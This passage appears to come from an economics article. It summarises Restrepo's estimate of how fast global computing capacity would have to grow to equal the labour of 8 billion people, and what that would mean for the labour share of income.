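Computing capacity would also have to grow a great deal before it far exceeded human labour. Restrepo puts the world's peak capacity at about 10²¹ operations a second and a human brain's at 10¹⁶ to 10¹⁸, so all computers together equal 1,000 to 100,000 brains. If AI needed as much computing as a brain does and capacity doubled every year, computers would match 8 billion people in 16 to 23 years. The labour share in his model could then be at most half, and after seven more doublings it would be below 1 percent.
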